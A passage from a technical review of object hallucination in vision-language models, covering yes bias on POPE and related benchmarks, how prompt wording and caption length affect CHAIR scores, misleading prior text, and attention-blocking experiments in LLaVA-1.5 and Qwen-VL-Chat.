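| InstructBLIP | 16% | 31% | 45% |

A "Yes" from one of the first three models gives almost no information about the image. LLaVA answered "Yes" to 2,861 of the 3,000 random questions, and the object was present in 52% of those cases, compared with 50% of all the questions. Its 139 "No" answers were far more informative, since 136 of them were right.

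LLaVA could therefore tell some absent objects from present ones, but its threshold for "Yes" was so low that it gave that answer to nearly every question. In signal detection terms, its sensitivity (d′) was about 1.5 and its criterion (c) about −2.1. With a neutral threshold, the same evidence would have given an accuracy of about 78% instead of 54%. This estimate is rough because it depends on only three cases in which LLaVA wrongly answered "No".

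LLaVA's captions also suggest that it perceived more than its yes/no answers show. In AMBER, it denied only 4.4% of the absent objects it was asked about, while 11.5% of the objects in its captions were hallucinated. AMBER lists an average of 4.9 plausible absent objects per image. LLaVA said yes to about 4.7 of them when asked, but only 5.5% of the objects in its captions came from the list, which would average about half an object in a caption that named ten.

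Li and colleagues also compared POPE scores with scores on ordinary questions about images. On A-OKVQA, a set of questions that often require general knowledge, LLaVA scored 50.5 and MiniGPT-4 scored 38.7. On POPE questions about images from A-OKVQA, LLaVA had an F1 of 66.6 and MiniGPT-4 had 72.5. LLaVA's lower POPE score didn't mean that it made less use of images in general, though its higher A-OKVQA score doesn't show that it recognized objects better, because A-OKVQA also tests other abilities.

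Wang and colleagues also asked LLaVA whether two objects in an image were in direct contact, and it answered "No" to 61% of the questions where that was correct. Its published scores imply that it answered "No" to about 45% of all the contact questions, while "No" was the correct answer to about 41%. It had no yes bias on these questions, though its accuracy was only 64%. The questions began with "Is there", as did those about absent objects. Yes bias can therefore depend on what a question is about as well as on the model.

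### Is POPE stable across wordings?

Li and colleagues present POPE as more stable than CHAIR when the prompt changes. They gave LLaVA four versions of the yes/no question and four caption prompts. The standard deviation was 0.78 for F1 on the yes/no questions and 3.22 for CHAIR_I on the captions.

However, LLaVA's F1 scores were all close to what a constant "Yes" achieves. Half of the questions concern present objects, so a model that always answers "Yes" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1:

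F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ (0.5 + 1) = 0.6667

F1 on balanced questions is 2r/(1 + r + f), where r is recall and f is the share of absent objects that the model affirms. LLaVA's recall was 99.8% with the original wording. If it was about 100% with every wording, each F1 score gives the approximate share of absent objects that the model denied with that wording.

| Wording | F1 | Absent objects denied |
|---|---|---|
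| Is there a … in the image? | 68.65 | 9% |
| Can you see a … in the image? | 67.58 | 4% |
| Does the image contain a …? | 66.83 | 1% |
| Have you noticed a … in the image? | 66.67 | 0% |

LLaVA said no to about one absent object in eleven with the first wording and probably to none with the last. F1 barely changes because it is near the minimum for a model that says yes to every present object. The stability may therefore come from LLaVA's yes bias, and the experiment doesn't show that POPE would be stable across wordings for a model that uses both answers.

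The wording of the question can matter for such models. In tests by Long and colleagues, rephrasing it more than doubled the share of captioned objects that LLaVA-1.5 denied.

### Choosing different absent objects

Li and colleagues based the popular and adversarial questions on errors they had found in captions. In four models' captions, the ten most frequent COCO objects made up 42% to 55% of the hallucinated objects per image. In photographs with a dining table, 56% to 66% of the hallucinated objects were among the ten that most often appear with dining tables.

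The same kinds of objects also mislead models when they answer questions. InstructBLIP's accuracy fell from 88.73% on random questions to 81.37% on popular ones and 74.37% on adversarial ones. MiniGPT-4's accuracy on the same three sets was 77.8%, 68.3% and 66.6%. A language prior that affects both captions and answers would produce this pattern. Missing labels could contribute, but Neuhaus and Hein found far too few of them to explain these drops.

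LLaVA's accuracy fell from 54.4% to 50.8%. This small drop doesn't show that LLaVA is robust, because its accuracy was already close to the 50% that always answering "Yes" achieves.

Li and colleagues also made a version of POPE in which an image segmentation program, SEEM, supplied the object labels for COCO images. Scores were lower on this version, which they attribute to SEEM's finer labels. On the adversarial questions, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 had similar yes rates in the original version (69% and 67%), but with SEEM's labels InstructBLIP's rose to 84% and MiniGPT-4's fell to 52%.

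### Pairs of nearly identical questions

LLaVA-1.5 seems largely free of its predecessor's yes bias. In *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026) measured yes rates of 50% on POPE's random questions, 52% on the popular ones and 58% on the adversarial ones. They then tested the model on six benchmarks made of pairs in which a small change to the image or the text turns the correct answer from "Yes" to "No".

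| Benchmark | What it tests | Correct "Yes" rate | Model's "Yes" rate | Pairs with both answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAF | Objects edited out of photographs | 34% | 45% | 79% |
| MME | Mostly knowledge, such as landmarks and films | 50% | 42% | 31% |
| NaturalBench | One caption, two similar images | 50% | 86% | 22% |
| HallusionBench | Illusions, text in images, reasoning | 42% | 90% | 10% |
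| SugarCrepe | One image, two similar captions | 50% | 92% | 15% |
| Winoground | Captions that differ only in word order | 50% | 95% | 7% |

Always answering "Yes" on a balanced benchmark gets half of the answers right but none of the pairs. Random guessing gets a quarter of the pairs right. LLaVA-1.5 did worse than random guessing on the last four benchmarks because it usually answered "Yes" to both halves of a pair. On MME, it answered "No" slightly more often than "Yes".

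Chan and colleagues suggest that the model relies on a coarse impression of the image and answers "Yes" when that isn't enough. This would explain why it does well on BEAF, where the question is about a whole object, and badly on Winoground, where both captions contain the same words. The clock question resembles BEAF more than Winoground, so LLaVA-1.5's 95% yes rate on Winoground doesn't apply to ordinary questions about objects.

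The researchers also lowered the yes rate without changing the image or the question. In the last quarter of the language model's layers, they shifted attention from the fixed text at the start of the input towards the image and the question. On Winoground, the yes rate fell from 95% to 75%, and the share of pairs with two right answers rose from 7% to 20%. On POPE, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.1% for the adversarial questions but fell from 90.4% to 88.7% for the random ones.

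They explain the mixed result on POPE by the finer detail that adversarial questions require. A change of threshold explains most of it more simply:

| POPE questions | Present objects affirmed | Absent objects affirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, before → after | 90% → 81% | 26% → 10% |
| Random, before → after | 90% → 81% | 9% → 3% |

In both sets, c moved by about 0.5 towards "No", while d′ rose by only 0.1 to 0.2. The shift in c improved accuracy on the adversarial questions, where the model had been biased towards "Yes", and reduced it on the random questions, where the model had almost no bias.

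Similar caution applies to the largest gain on HallusionBench. When the researchers moved all of this attention to the question and none to the image, accuracy rose from 45.6% to 58.0%. But always answering "No" would have scored 57.8%, and the model got only 23% of pairs right, close to what coin flips would get. Correcting a yes bias can raise a score a lot without the model getting much more information from the image.

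### Questions that take the object for granted

Unlike "Is there a clock?", the question "Where is the clock?" presupposes that there is one. *Towards a Systematic Evaluation of Hallucinations in Large-Vision Language Models* (Seth, Manocha and Agarwal, 2024) compares direct questions with three kinds of indirect prompt, which ask where an object is, what surrounds it, or what would happen if someone removed it. The table gives accuracy on ordinary visible objects from COCO images.

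| Question | LLaVA-1.5 | mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen2-VL | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 74.5% | 88.2% | 87.3% | 84.6% |
| Location | 82.2% | 65.5% | 81.3% | 77.6% |
| Surroundings | 59.5% | 57.3% | 70.4% | 64.6% |
| Removal | 47.3% | 51.4% | 51.2% | 55.6% |

LLaVA-1.5 did better on the location questions than on the direct ones, so presupposing an object doesn't always make the answer worse. But all four models did badly when asked to imagine removing the object. This is partly because the scoring software counted a reply as "No" if it contained a word such as "no", "not" or "never", and as "Yes" otherwise. A reply that accepts the premise of "What if we removed the car from the image?" may therefore count as "Yes" without claiming that there is a car.

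Misunderstanding of the task is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Seth and colleagues also told the models to answer "no" if the object was absent, which changed accuracy by at most 1.3 points. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 3.4 points.

Seth and colleagues replaced the image with random noise to see how models respond when it contains no objects. The correct answer to every question was therefore "No".

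| Question about noise | LLaVA-1.5 answered "No" | mPLUG-Owl2 answered "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 69% | 72% |
| Surroundings | 15% | 16% |
| Removal | 10% | 12% |

The large differences between the rows must come from the questions, because the noise gave the models nothing to perceive. An affirmative reply to a question about surroundings is therefore poor evidence that either model has detected the object. The figures don't cover direct yes/no questions, which the models handled well according to Seth and colleagues. Noise may also be easier to reject than a real kitchen without a clock, because it doesn't look like a photograph or suggest any objects.

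Lovenia, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Negative Object Presence Evaluation (NOPE) to Measure Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, removed "Yes" and "No" as answers. They used ChatGPT to generate roughly 29,500 questions about absent objects, whose correct answers were words such as "none", "nowhere" or "zero", and added similar questions from existing collections. All ten models they tested, including InstructBLIP, gave the exact expected answer less than 10% of the time. When any word from a list of negative words counted as correct, the best score was 17.9%.

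InstructBLIP scored 17.7% by this looser rule, although on POPE it had answered "No" for 55% to 84% of absent objects. The two tests use different images and questions, but a gap this large suggests that the ability to say "No" to a direct question doesn't carry over well to a question that presupposes the object.

The scoring also makes the gap look larger than it is. Lovenia and colleagues acknowledge that the correct answer "There is no spoon in the picture" would get no credit for the question "Where is the spoon in the picture?". People judged only about 92% of a sample of the questions to be valid, but the faulty ones are far too few to explain such low scores.

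A lack of training examples with "none" as the answer probably also contributes to the low scores. Only about 0.4% of the questions in the existing collections that the researchers examined had "none" or a similar word as their answer. The models trained on question answering did better on "How many" and "Who" questions than on questions about colours, objects or locations. "Zero" is a more usual answer to "How many" than "none" is to a question about a colour. The low scores therefore reflect learned answer formats as well as what the models perceived.

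### Multiple choice, negation and probabilities

Asking a model which of two objects is in the image reduces the influence of yes bias, because a general preference for "Yes" doesn't favor either object. With the first LLaVA's estimated d′ of 1.5, an unbiased choice between a present and an absent object would be right about 86% of the time, compared with the model's actual yes/no accuracy of 54%. Most of this improvement would come from removing the bias, and the rest from having a second object to compare. This fits the finding by Zhang, Yuan and colleagues that some models did better on multiple-choice questions. Multiple choice can introduce a preference for certain positions, however, so the tester has to vary the order of the options.

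Pairing a statement with its negation reveals a model's yes/no bias but doesn't remove it. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave the same answer to every statement and its negation. Statements work better than questions for this test because "Yes" to "Is there no clock in the image?" could mean either that there is a clock or that there isn't.

A tester with access to the model's probabilities can also compare the probability of "Yes" across objects instead of using the model's written answers. If "Yes" has a probability of 99% for a keyboard that is in the image and 90% for a mouse that isn't, the model answers "Yes" to both, but it ranks them correctly, and a threshold of 95% would separate them. Wang and Lai ranked the objects in LLaVA-1.5's captions this way.

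The tester has to set such a threshold on images outside the test set, or the result will look better than it is. The right value also depends on the questions. LLaVA-1.5's usual threshold gives balanced answers on POPE's random questions but too many "Yes" answers on the adversarial ones. If a model gives an absent object a higher "Yes" score than a present one, no threshold can classify both correctly.

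### Models that lean towards "No"

Not every early model had a yes bias. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4V answered "No" to 60.3% of AMBER's questions and Qwen-VL to 58.2%, but their published scores show that these figures cover only the questions about attributes, such as colour and number. "No" was the right answer to half of those questions. Qwen-VL's figure is doubtful because its precision and recall on the same questions imply that it answered "No" only about 47% of the time. GPT-4V's figures are consistent with each other and can be compared with LLaVA-1.5's.

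| Attribute questions | GPT-4V | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" answers | 39.7% | 71.0% |
| "Yes" answers that are right | 88% | 65% |
| "No" answers | 60.3% | 29.0% |
| "No" answers that are right | 75% | 88% |

Each model's less frequent answer is its more reliable one. GPT-4V wrongly rejected 30% of the true attributes and accepted 9% of the false ones, while LLaVA-1.5 rejected 7% of the true ones and accepted 49% of the false ones. GPT-4V's d′ was somewhat higher (1.8 against 1.5), but the models differed more in their threshold for answering "Yes". A "No" from GPT-4V is therefore weaker evidence than a "No" from LLaVA-1.5, even though GPT-4V is the better model overall.

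These results don't establish that GPT-4V leans towards "No" when asked about objects, since AMBER's existence questions are all about absent ones.

### Recent models

Direct evidence on yes bias in models from 2025 and 2026 is limited. Extreme yes bias of the kind seen in 2023 is evidently avoidable on simple object questions. But tests by Long and colleagues and by Neuhaus and Hein showed that newer models still differ considerably in how readily they answer "Yes".

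Even the strongest models of late 2026 can answer simple visual questions inconsistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 text and image questions that people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all variants in a group. The best of them reached 92.4%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies that model as GPT-6.2 Astra.

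Such a drop can occur even if models aren't especially sensitive to wording. If each answer has an independent 97% chance of being right, four answers will all be right only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also built the exam from questions that at least one of five models got wrong in testing, so the scores probably understate how reliable models are on easy questions in general.

The exam's published examples are questions about how many mugs have no steam rising from them and what colour certain letters in a neon sign are. It doesn't measure yes bias, but visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and additional reasoning helped much less with these questions than with text. A single disagreement between a caption and an answer could therefore be a chance error even in one of these models.

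## Changing the caption request and the text already written

The wording of a request affects captions as much as the wording of a question affects answers. Li and colleagues had five models from 2023 describe COCO images twice, once after "Generate a short caption of the image" and once after "Provide a brief description of the given image". Four of the models wrote much longer responses to the second request and hallucinated more.

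| Model | Mean words | CHAIR_I | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_S expected from length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 35.8 → 98.5 | 14.8 → 30.2 | 25.4 → 76.8 | 55 |
| LLaVA | 64.3 → 90.7 | 10.5 → 18.8 | 32.7 → 62.7 | 43 |
| MultiModal-GPT | 11.6 → 45.7 | 11.1 → 18.2 | 15.0 → 36.2 | 47 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 24.7 → 116.2 | 6.7 → 9.2 | 9.5 → 31.5 | 37 |
| InstructBLIP | 8.5 → 7.5 | 2.6 → 2.5 | 3.7 → 3.4 | 3 |

The last column gives the share of captions that would contain a false object if every word carried the same risk as in the short captions. For LLaVA this is 1 − (1 − 0.327)^(90.7/64.3), or 43%. The estimate is rough because it treats all of a model's captions as equally long.

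LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl hallucinated far more than expected from the additional words alone, so the second request must have changed what they wrote as well as how much. MiniGPT-4's captions grew almost fivefold, yet its CHAIR_I rose by only 2.5 points and its CHAIR_S stayed slightly below the expected value. Two models can therefore write descriptions of similar length but differ greatly in how many false objects they add.

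InstructBLIP's good hallucination scores come from very short captions. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) prompted InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl for both short and long captions. InstructBLIP hallucinated about ten times as much in its long captions as in its short ones, which put it roughly level with mPLUG-Owl.

The size of the effect also depends on the model. *Evaluation and Analysis of Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) compared four prompts. LLaVA's hallucination rate stayed between 18.6% and 20.0%, while MiniGPT-4's ranged from 35.5% to 69.7%. "Generate a caption for this image." produced the fewest hallucinations on average and shorter replies.

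### Length changes which model looks better

In *Toward a Stable, Fair, and Comprehensive Evaluation of Object Hallucination*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the effect of caption length more systematically by giving 12 models 25 different requests to describe 256 COCO images. Gemini-Pro-Vision wrote 101 words on average for one request and 20 for another. For each model, CHAIR_I rose roughly linearly with mean caption length across the 25 requests, with correlations from 0.75 to 0.99.

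The lines have different slopes, so they can cross:

InstructBLIP: CHAIR_I = 0.138 × words − 0.4

LLaVA: CHAIR_I = 0.054 × words + 6.1

InstructBLIP has a lower hallucination rate than LLaVA at 20 words (2.4% against 7.2%) but a higher one at 100 words (13.4% against 11.5%). The two rates are equal at about 78 words.

Jiang and colleagues found a similar reversal between InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5. In descriptions of about ten tokens, InstructBLIP was free of hallucinations 89.1% of the time and LLaVA-1.5 55.7%. In descriptions of 80 to 85 tokens, InstructBLIP fell to 35.5% and LLaVA-1.5 to 44.6%. InstructBLIP's rank among six models dropped from second to fourth.

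Caption length therefore affects any comparison with yes/no answers. InstructBLIP did best on the original POPE test, and its caption results agree with that ranking when the captions are short but not when they are long.

Wei and colleagues conclude that the wording of a request affects hallucination only through the length of the caption. Their correlations are strong but can't establish this, because a request that produces a long caption usually also asks for more detail. A longer caption has to include less obvious objects, and these may be the source of the errors. In *Behind the Magic, MERLIM* (2023), models that named more objects found more of those in the image, but a smaller share of the objects they named were actually there. A lower threshold for mentioning an object would also produce this pattern.

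Response length also doesn't determine the hallucination rate once a model's training changes. *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization* (2026) reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's responses containing a hallucination from 46.3% to 5.1%, and reports that responses stayed about as long as before.

### False objects tend to come late

Wang and colleagues found that four of their better models put most false objects in the middle and later parts of the captions. They suggest that errors accumulate as the text grows.

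They also cut the captions off at different points and scored what was left. The longer the remaining text, the more real objects it covered and the more often it contained a hallucination. Both increases follow partly from the definitions. A later cut keeps everything an earlier cut kept, so neither coverage nor the share of captions with a hallucination can fall. The test does show that stopping a model early avoids some errors but loses real objects.

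Raising the limit on reply length increases hallucination only modestly. In *Evaluation and Analysis of Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, the hallucination rate rose from 33.1% to 37.0% when the limit went from 128 to 1,024 tokens. The rise was presumably small because many replies ended before they reached 128 tokens. The long replies often began with a concise description and then added invented details.

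Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, measured an object's position as the place of its word in the response divided by the response's length. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen-VL-Chat and MiniGPT-4 on 500 COCO images. For each model, in a random pair of one false and one real object, the false one had the later position about 71% of the time.

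An object's position in the caption is still a poor way to detect hallucinations on its own. For LLaVA-1.5, a position cutoff that wrongly flagged 5% of the real objects caught only 4.3% of the hallucinated ones. The very end of a caption apparently contains no more hallucinations than the rest, probably because many captions end with a sentence about the general atmosphere that repeats objects already named.

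### Is it the length or what the text has covered?

False objects appear more often late in a caption, so the risk per word must rise as the caption goes on. To test whether length itself causes this rise, Zheng and colleagues changed what the model had left to describe.

One experiment used 50 COCO images, each cropped to a central square with about a third of the original area, and the objects were relabelled by hand. Another used whole images but put two sentences describing the image into the prompt, then asked the model for other details. In both experiments, false objects appeared earlier in the response.

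The second result may arise because a caption usually opens with the obvious objects, and if the prompt has already described them, the response starts with what would have been its third sentence. To separate this effect from that of prompt length, the researchers compared prompts containing zero, one or two sentences of description, each padded to four sentences with filler such as "It doesn't have to be important, just whatever comes to mind." False objects appeared earlier when the prompt contained more description, so their timing depended on how much of the picture the preceding text had covered, not on the number of sentences.

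Zheng and colleagues attribute this to a demand for completeness. The model has to keep adding new objects without repeating itself, and when it runs out of objects it has recognised, it adds others that would fit the scene. A cropped image contains fewer objects, so the model runs out sooner. In one of their examples, LLaVA-1.5 describes a large museum clock and the signs around it, then mentions "a few other objects in the scene" and adds a chair and a bottle.

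These experiments are evidence against two simpler explanations. A fixed risk of hallucination per word can't explain why prompts of similar length had different effects. Errors that build on earlier errors also can't be the only cause, because the sentences added to the prompt were true.

But the experiments don't rule out that the remaining objects are just harder to recognise. Wang and Lai found that yes/no answers were also less reliable for objects that captions mention late, even when the model saw only the image and the question. Cropping may add to the difficulty by cutting objects in half. The researchers also measured where false objects appeared in the captions, and false objects can appear earlier without increasing in number.

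Zheng and colleagues gave the models five different prompts for each image and counted how often the same false object came back. Only about 30% of the false mentions were of objects that appeared in just one of the five responses. Because this figure counts an object once for each response that mentions it, recurring objects weigh more, and between 46% and 68% of the distinct false objects must have appeared only once. Hallucinations that recur under different prompts can't depend on the exact words that came before, but the others may.

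The researchers also asked the models to imagine what might lie outside the frame in each of eight directions. They scored an object higher the more often a model imagined it, and lower if the model cited it as visible. False objects in the captions scored higher than real ones in 77.5% of comparisons for LLaVA-1.5 and 81.3% for Qwen-VL-Chat, but only 60.5% for MiniGPT-4. Many caption hallucinations in the first two models thus resemble guesses about what lies outside the frame.

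### Replacing or planting a sentence

Earlier errors in a caption do contribute to later ones, even if they aren't the only cause. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary captions with captions whose second sentence they had cleared of false objects. The sentences after the cleared one contained fewer false objects and more real ones. Clearing the third sentence had a similar effect.

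This is consistent with the finding that true descriptions make hallucinations appear earlier, because the two studies made different comparisons. Zheng and colleagues compared a true description with no description, whereas Peng and colleagues compared a sentence without false objects with the model's usual sentence. The risk of hallucination can rise both because the caption has already mentioned the obvious objects and because it has already named a false one.

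A false statement influences the model much more when the model has to answer a question about it. Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*, collected 4,973 questions about photographs and had ChatGPT write a false description for each that implied a wrong answer. They placed the description in the conversation as if the model had written it, then asked the question. For comparison, they asked the same question alone, after a true description, and after an exchange unrelated to the image. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

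| Before the question | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen-VL-Chat | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.2 | 77.9 | 75.2 |
| Unrelated exchange | 65.4 | 74.6 | 74.7 |
| True description | 89.3 | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| False description | 15.0 | 20.0 | 2.6 |

The unrelated exchange lowered accuracy only a little, so a longer conversation can't explain the collapse after a false description. The models seem to take the answer from the text whenever the text contains one, which helps if the description is true. With the false description, LLaVA-1.5 gave the planted wrong answer to 78% of the questions it had answered correctly without a description. For invented objects, the share was close to 100% across the models. Telling LLaVA-1.5 to base its answer on the image didn't help, and its accuracy fell slightly further, to 13.4%.

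GPT-4V was much less affected. Its accuracy fell from 60.5% to 52.0%, and it gave the planted answer to 23% of the questions it had answered correctly without the false description. In some replies it corrected the description. The 60.5% is low partly because GPT-4V refused to answer about 12% of the questions.

Descriptions written by ChatGPT may mislead a model more than its own errors do, so Zhong and colleagues ran a smaller test using hallucinations that GPT-4V, LLaVA-1.5 and mPLUG-Owl2 had produced themselves. On questions the models could answer correctly without the description, more than 59% of their answers with it repeated the hallucination.

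Wang and Lai found a far smaller effect, with 14% to 24% of denials changing to "Yes". They included the caption only up to the object's first mention, whereas Zhong and colleagues used descriptions that contained the whole false claim. The words leading up to a false object may therefore influence the answer moderately, and the claim itself much more. This explanation is tentative because the studies also used different questions.

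### Common objects and their usual companions

Li and colleagues found that about half of the hallucinated objects in the captions they analysed were among COCO's ten most frequent objects, and 67% to 75% were among its 30 most frequent. In photographs with a dining table, 83% to 91% of the hallucinated objects were among the 30 that most often appear with dining tables. People and chairs are common both in general and around tables, so the two lists probably overlap and the figures aren't independent evidence.

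Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with people. When an image showed people, or a model wrongly mentioned them, the most common false objects included boats, backpacks and benches. The open models often added people who weren't there, while GPT-4V more often added background such as sky, sun and clouds.

These counts show that associations between objects matter, but not whether the picture or the caption triggers them. A photograph of a dining table usually leads to a caption with the words "dining table", and either could prompt the model to mention a chair. The caption isn't always needed, since POPE's adversarial questions ask about objects that often appear with those in the picture, without a caption, and still lead to more false "Yes" answers.

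### Comparing captions and answers on equal terms

Zheng and colleagues also ran a version of POPE on captions. They had LLaVA-1.5 describe each POPE image in detail, then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judge whether the caption mentioned the object that POPE asks about. Their results can be compared with the yes/no answers that Chan and colleagues obtained from LLaVA-1.5, because both cover the same kinds of object.

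| LLaVA-1.5 | Random questions | Adversarial questions |
|---|---|---|
| Present objects mentioned in caption | 72% | 72% |
| Present objects affirmed in answer | 90% | 90% |
| Absent objects mentioned in caption | 2% | 11% |
| Absent objects affirmed in answer | 9% | 26% |

In signal detection terms, captions and answers distinguish present from absent objects about equally well. The sensitivity (d′) is 2.7 for captions and 2.6 for answers on the random questions, and 1.8 and 1.9 on the adversarial ones. The criterion (c) is 0.6 to 0.7 higher for captions, which means that it takes more evidence for an object to be mentioned in a caption than to get a yes answer. From random to adversarial objects, the rate of false mentions in captions rises sixfold, while the rate of false yes answers rises only threefold. A stricter threshold for captions is enough to produce this difference, so it doesn't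 show that captions rely more on associations.

The comparison still doesn't control for context, because the caption mentions an object after several sentences of text, while the answer comes right after the question. Asking the question after the caption would make the preceding text more similar. But once the caption contains the claim, the model tends to repeat it in its answer, so agreement is weak evidence about the image. Asking the question alone avoids this but changes both the task and the preceding text.

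A better compromise is to stop the caption just before the false object and ask the question there, since the preceding text is the same but doesn't yet contain the claim. An unrelated exchange of similar length can serve as a further control. One could also ask the question before requesting the caption, which neither Zhong and colleagues nor Wang and Lai did. Their results suggest that a false "Yes" would make the object more likely to appear in the caption.

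### Evidence for an object and the demand for another one

A caption may name an object that isn't in the image because the model has strong but misleading evidence for it, or because the request calls for more objects than the model has good evidence for. Suppose a model answers "Yes" whenever its evidence for an object exceeds 1, but its caption names the three objects with the strongest evidence, however weak that evidence is. Two invented photographs illustrate the effect.

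| Photograph | Evidence for present objects | Evidence for an absent object | Caption | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly empty kitchen | person 3.1, sink 2.5 | clock 0.6 | Mentions the clock | "No" |
| Busy street | person 3.2, car 2.8, bus 2.5 | traffic light 1.3 | Omits the traffic light | "Yes" |

The kitchen has only two real objects, so the clock takes third place even though the evidence for it is weak. The street has enough real objects that the traffic light is left out. This kind of model produces both caption-only and answer-only hallucinations without any noise, which a single pair of thresholds can't do. It also predicts that caption-only hallucinations should be more common in photographs with few objects, and answer-only ones in crowded photographs. The cropping experiment fits the first prediction, but a direct test would have to count contradictions by the number of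 objects in the picture.

Real captions have no fixed quota, and not every false object comes from a demand for more. Some errors remain in very short captions, where that demand is weak. Jiang and colleagues found hallucinations in 44% of LLaVA-1.5's ten-token descriptions of COCO images, but most of these errors were about relations between real objects. About 14% of the short descriptions contained an invented object, with or without a story around it, compared with 46% of the long ones.

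If the same images produced the errors at both lengths, about 30% of the long descriptions with an invented object would have had one even in a short caption. The demand for detail could then account for at most the other 70%, because a longer caption also gives the model room to mention false objects that it would also have affirmed if asked. LLaVA-1.5 denies 25% to 62% of its captioned hallucinations when asked about them, depending on the test, which is below that limit.

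## Blocking the paths from image to answer

Changing the prompt or the preceding text shows what a reply depends on, but not how information about the image reaches it. To trace that route, researchers keep the image and the request the same and cut connections inside the model. When they cut the direct connections from the image to LLaVA-1.5's replies, its captions got much worse, but its yes/no answers hardly changed.

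### Three routes

The language model inside LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads. Every token has an internal state, a list of numbers that each layer updates. Information moves between tokens only through the attention heads. A head gives every earlier token a weight and adds a weighted mixture of those tokens' contents to the current token's state.

A token can draw only on tokens that come before it. The image comes first, then the user's text, then the reply, so three routes lead to a word in the reply:

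- **Image → question text → reply.** The word "clock" in the question takes in information about the image, and the reply reads it from there.
- **Image → reply.** The reply reads the visual tokens directly.
- **Earlier text → reply.** The reply reads words already in the conversation, including its own. These words may carry information from the image, but they also bring associations, such as a clock with a kitchen.

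Because the image comes before the request, its tokens have the same states whether the user asks for a description or about a clock. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) point out in *What's in the Image?* that these states also stay fixed while the model writes. A caption that mentions a clock and a "no" when asked about it therefore start from the same encoding of the image. They can differ only in how the model reads that encoding and what it does with the result.

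### How a block works

Within a head, each earlier token j gets a score sⱼ for how well it matches what the current token is looking for. The head turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of token j = exp(sⱼ) ÷ Σₖ exp(sₖ)

Researchers block a path by setting the relevant attention scores to minus infinity, which makes those weights zero. This is called attention masking or attention knockout. The other weights grow in proportion, so the total is still 100%. If a reply token gives 20% of its attention to the image, 60% to the question and 20% to earlier words of the reply, blocking the image raises the last two to 75% and 25%.

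### The same block on captions and answers

Qian, Zheng and colleagues (2025) applied the method to LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat in *Intervene-All-Paths*. One block stopped the reply from attending to the image. The other, which they tested only on POPE, stopped the user's text from attending to the image. The POPE columns give accuracy in percent.

| Model and blocked route | POPE random | POPE popular | POPE adversarial | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I |
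|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, none | 85.1 | 83.7 | 80.9 | 52.2 | 14.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5, image → reply | 83.2 | 82.0 | 79.7 | 62.4 | 32.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5, image → question text | 52.9 | 47.8 | 48.9 | – | – |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, none | 84.5 | 83.4 | 80.5 | 43.4 | 13.5 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, image → reply | 83.4 | 83.1 | 80.9 | 78.4 | 48.0 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, image → question text | 49.5 | 51.2 | 50.6 | – | – |

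When the reply could not attend directly to the image, LLaVA-1.5 lost only one to two points of accuracy on POPE, but the share of false objects in its captions more than doubled. The contrast was stronger in Qwen-VL-Chat. When the question text could not attend to the image, both models fell to about 50% on POPE, the level of guessing, even though the reply could still attend to every visual token.

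Accuracy and F1 together show what kind of errors the blocks caused. When the reply's access was blocked, LLaVA-1.5 affirmed about 73% of present objects, down from about 77%. It still affirmed 6% of absent objects on the random questions, and on the adversarial ones that share fell from 15% to 13%. The block therefore caused a few more denials but no additional discriminative hallucinations.

Blocking the question text's access to the image exposed the models' response biases. LLaVA-1.5 then answered "Yes" for about 68% of present objects and 63% to 73% of absent ones, while Qwen-VL-Chat did so for only 20% to 25% of each group. LLaVA-1.5 wrongly answered "Yes" more often for popular objects than for random ones, as expected if it relied on a language prior.

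The POPE result could be trivial if the block covered only the words the model had already written. The model computes the first word of its reply at the last position of the prompt, so such a block would not affect a one-word answer. Qian and colleagues don't specify how they treated this position. The block probably did cover it, because the share of present objects that LLaVA-1.5 affirmed fell by three to four points on all three question sets.

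Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, avoided this ambiguity by blocking each group of positions separately. They had Qwen2.5-VL-32B count a named kind of object in 100 photographs and reply with just the number. Accuracy fell when they blocked the question text's access to the image, but they found no loss when they blocked access for the positions between question and answer, or for the answer itself. Counting is harder than confirming that an object is there, but the question names the object in both cases. The result also extends the finding to a newer and much larger model.

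### What a caption loses

Qian and colleagues took their blocking test from Kaduri and colleagues, who had applied it to captions by InternVL2-76B, which is about ten times the size of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Kaduri and colleagues had the model describe 80 COCO images with and without the block, then used GPT-4 to compare the objects in the two versions. They measured agreement with F1. Even nearly unchanged descriptions scored only about 0.8, because GPT-4 didn't always list the same objects.

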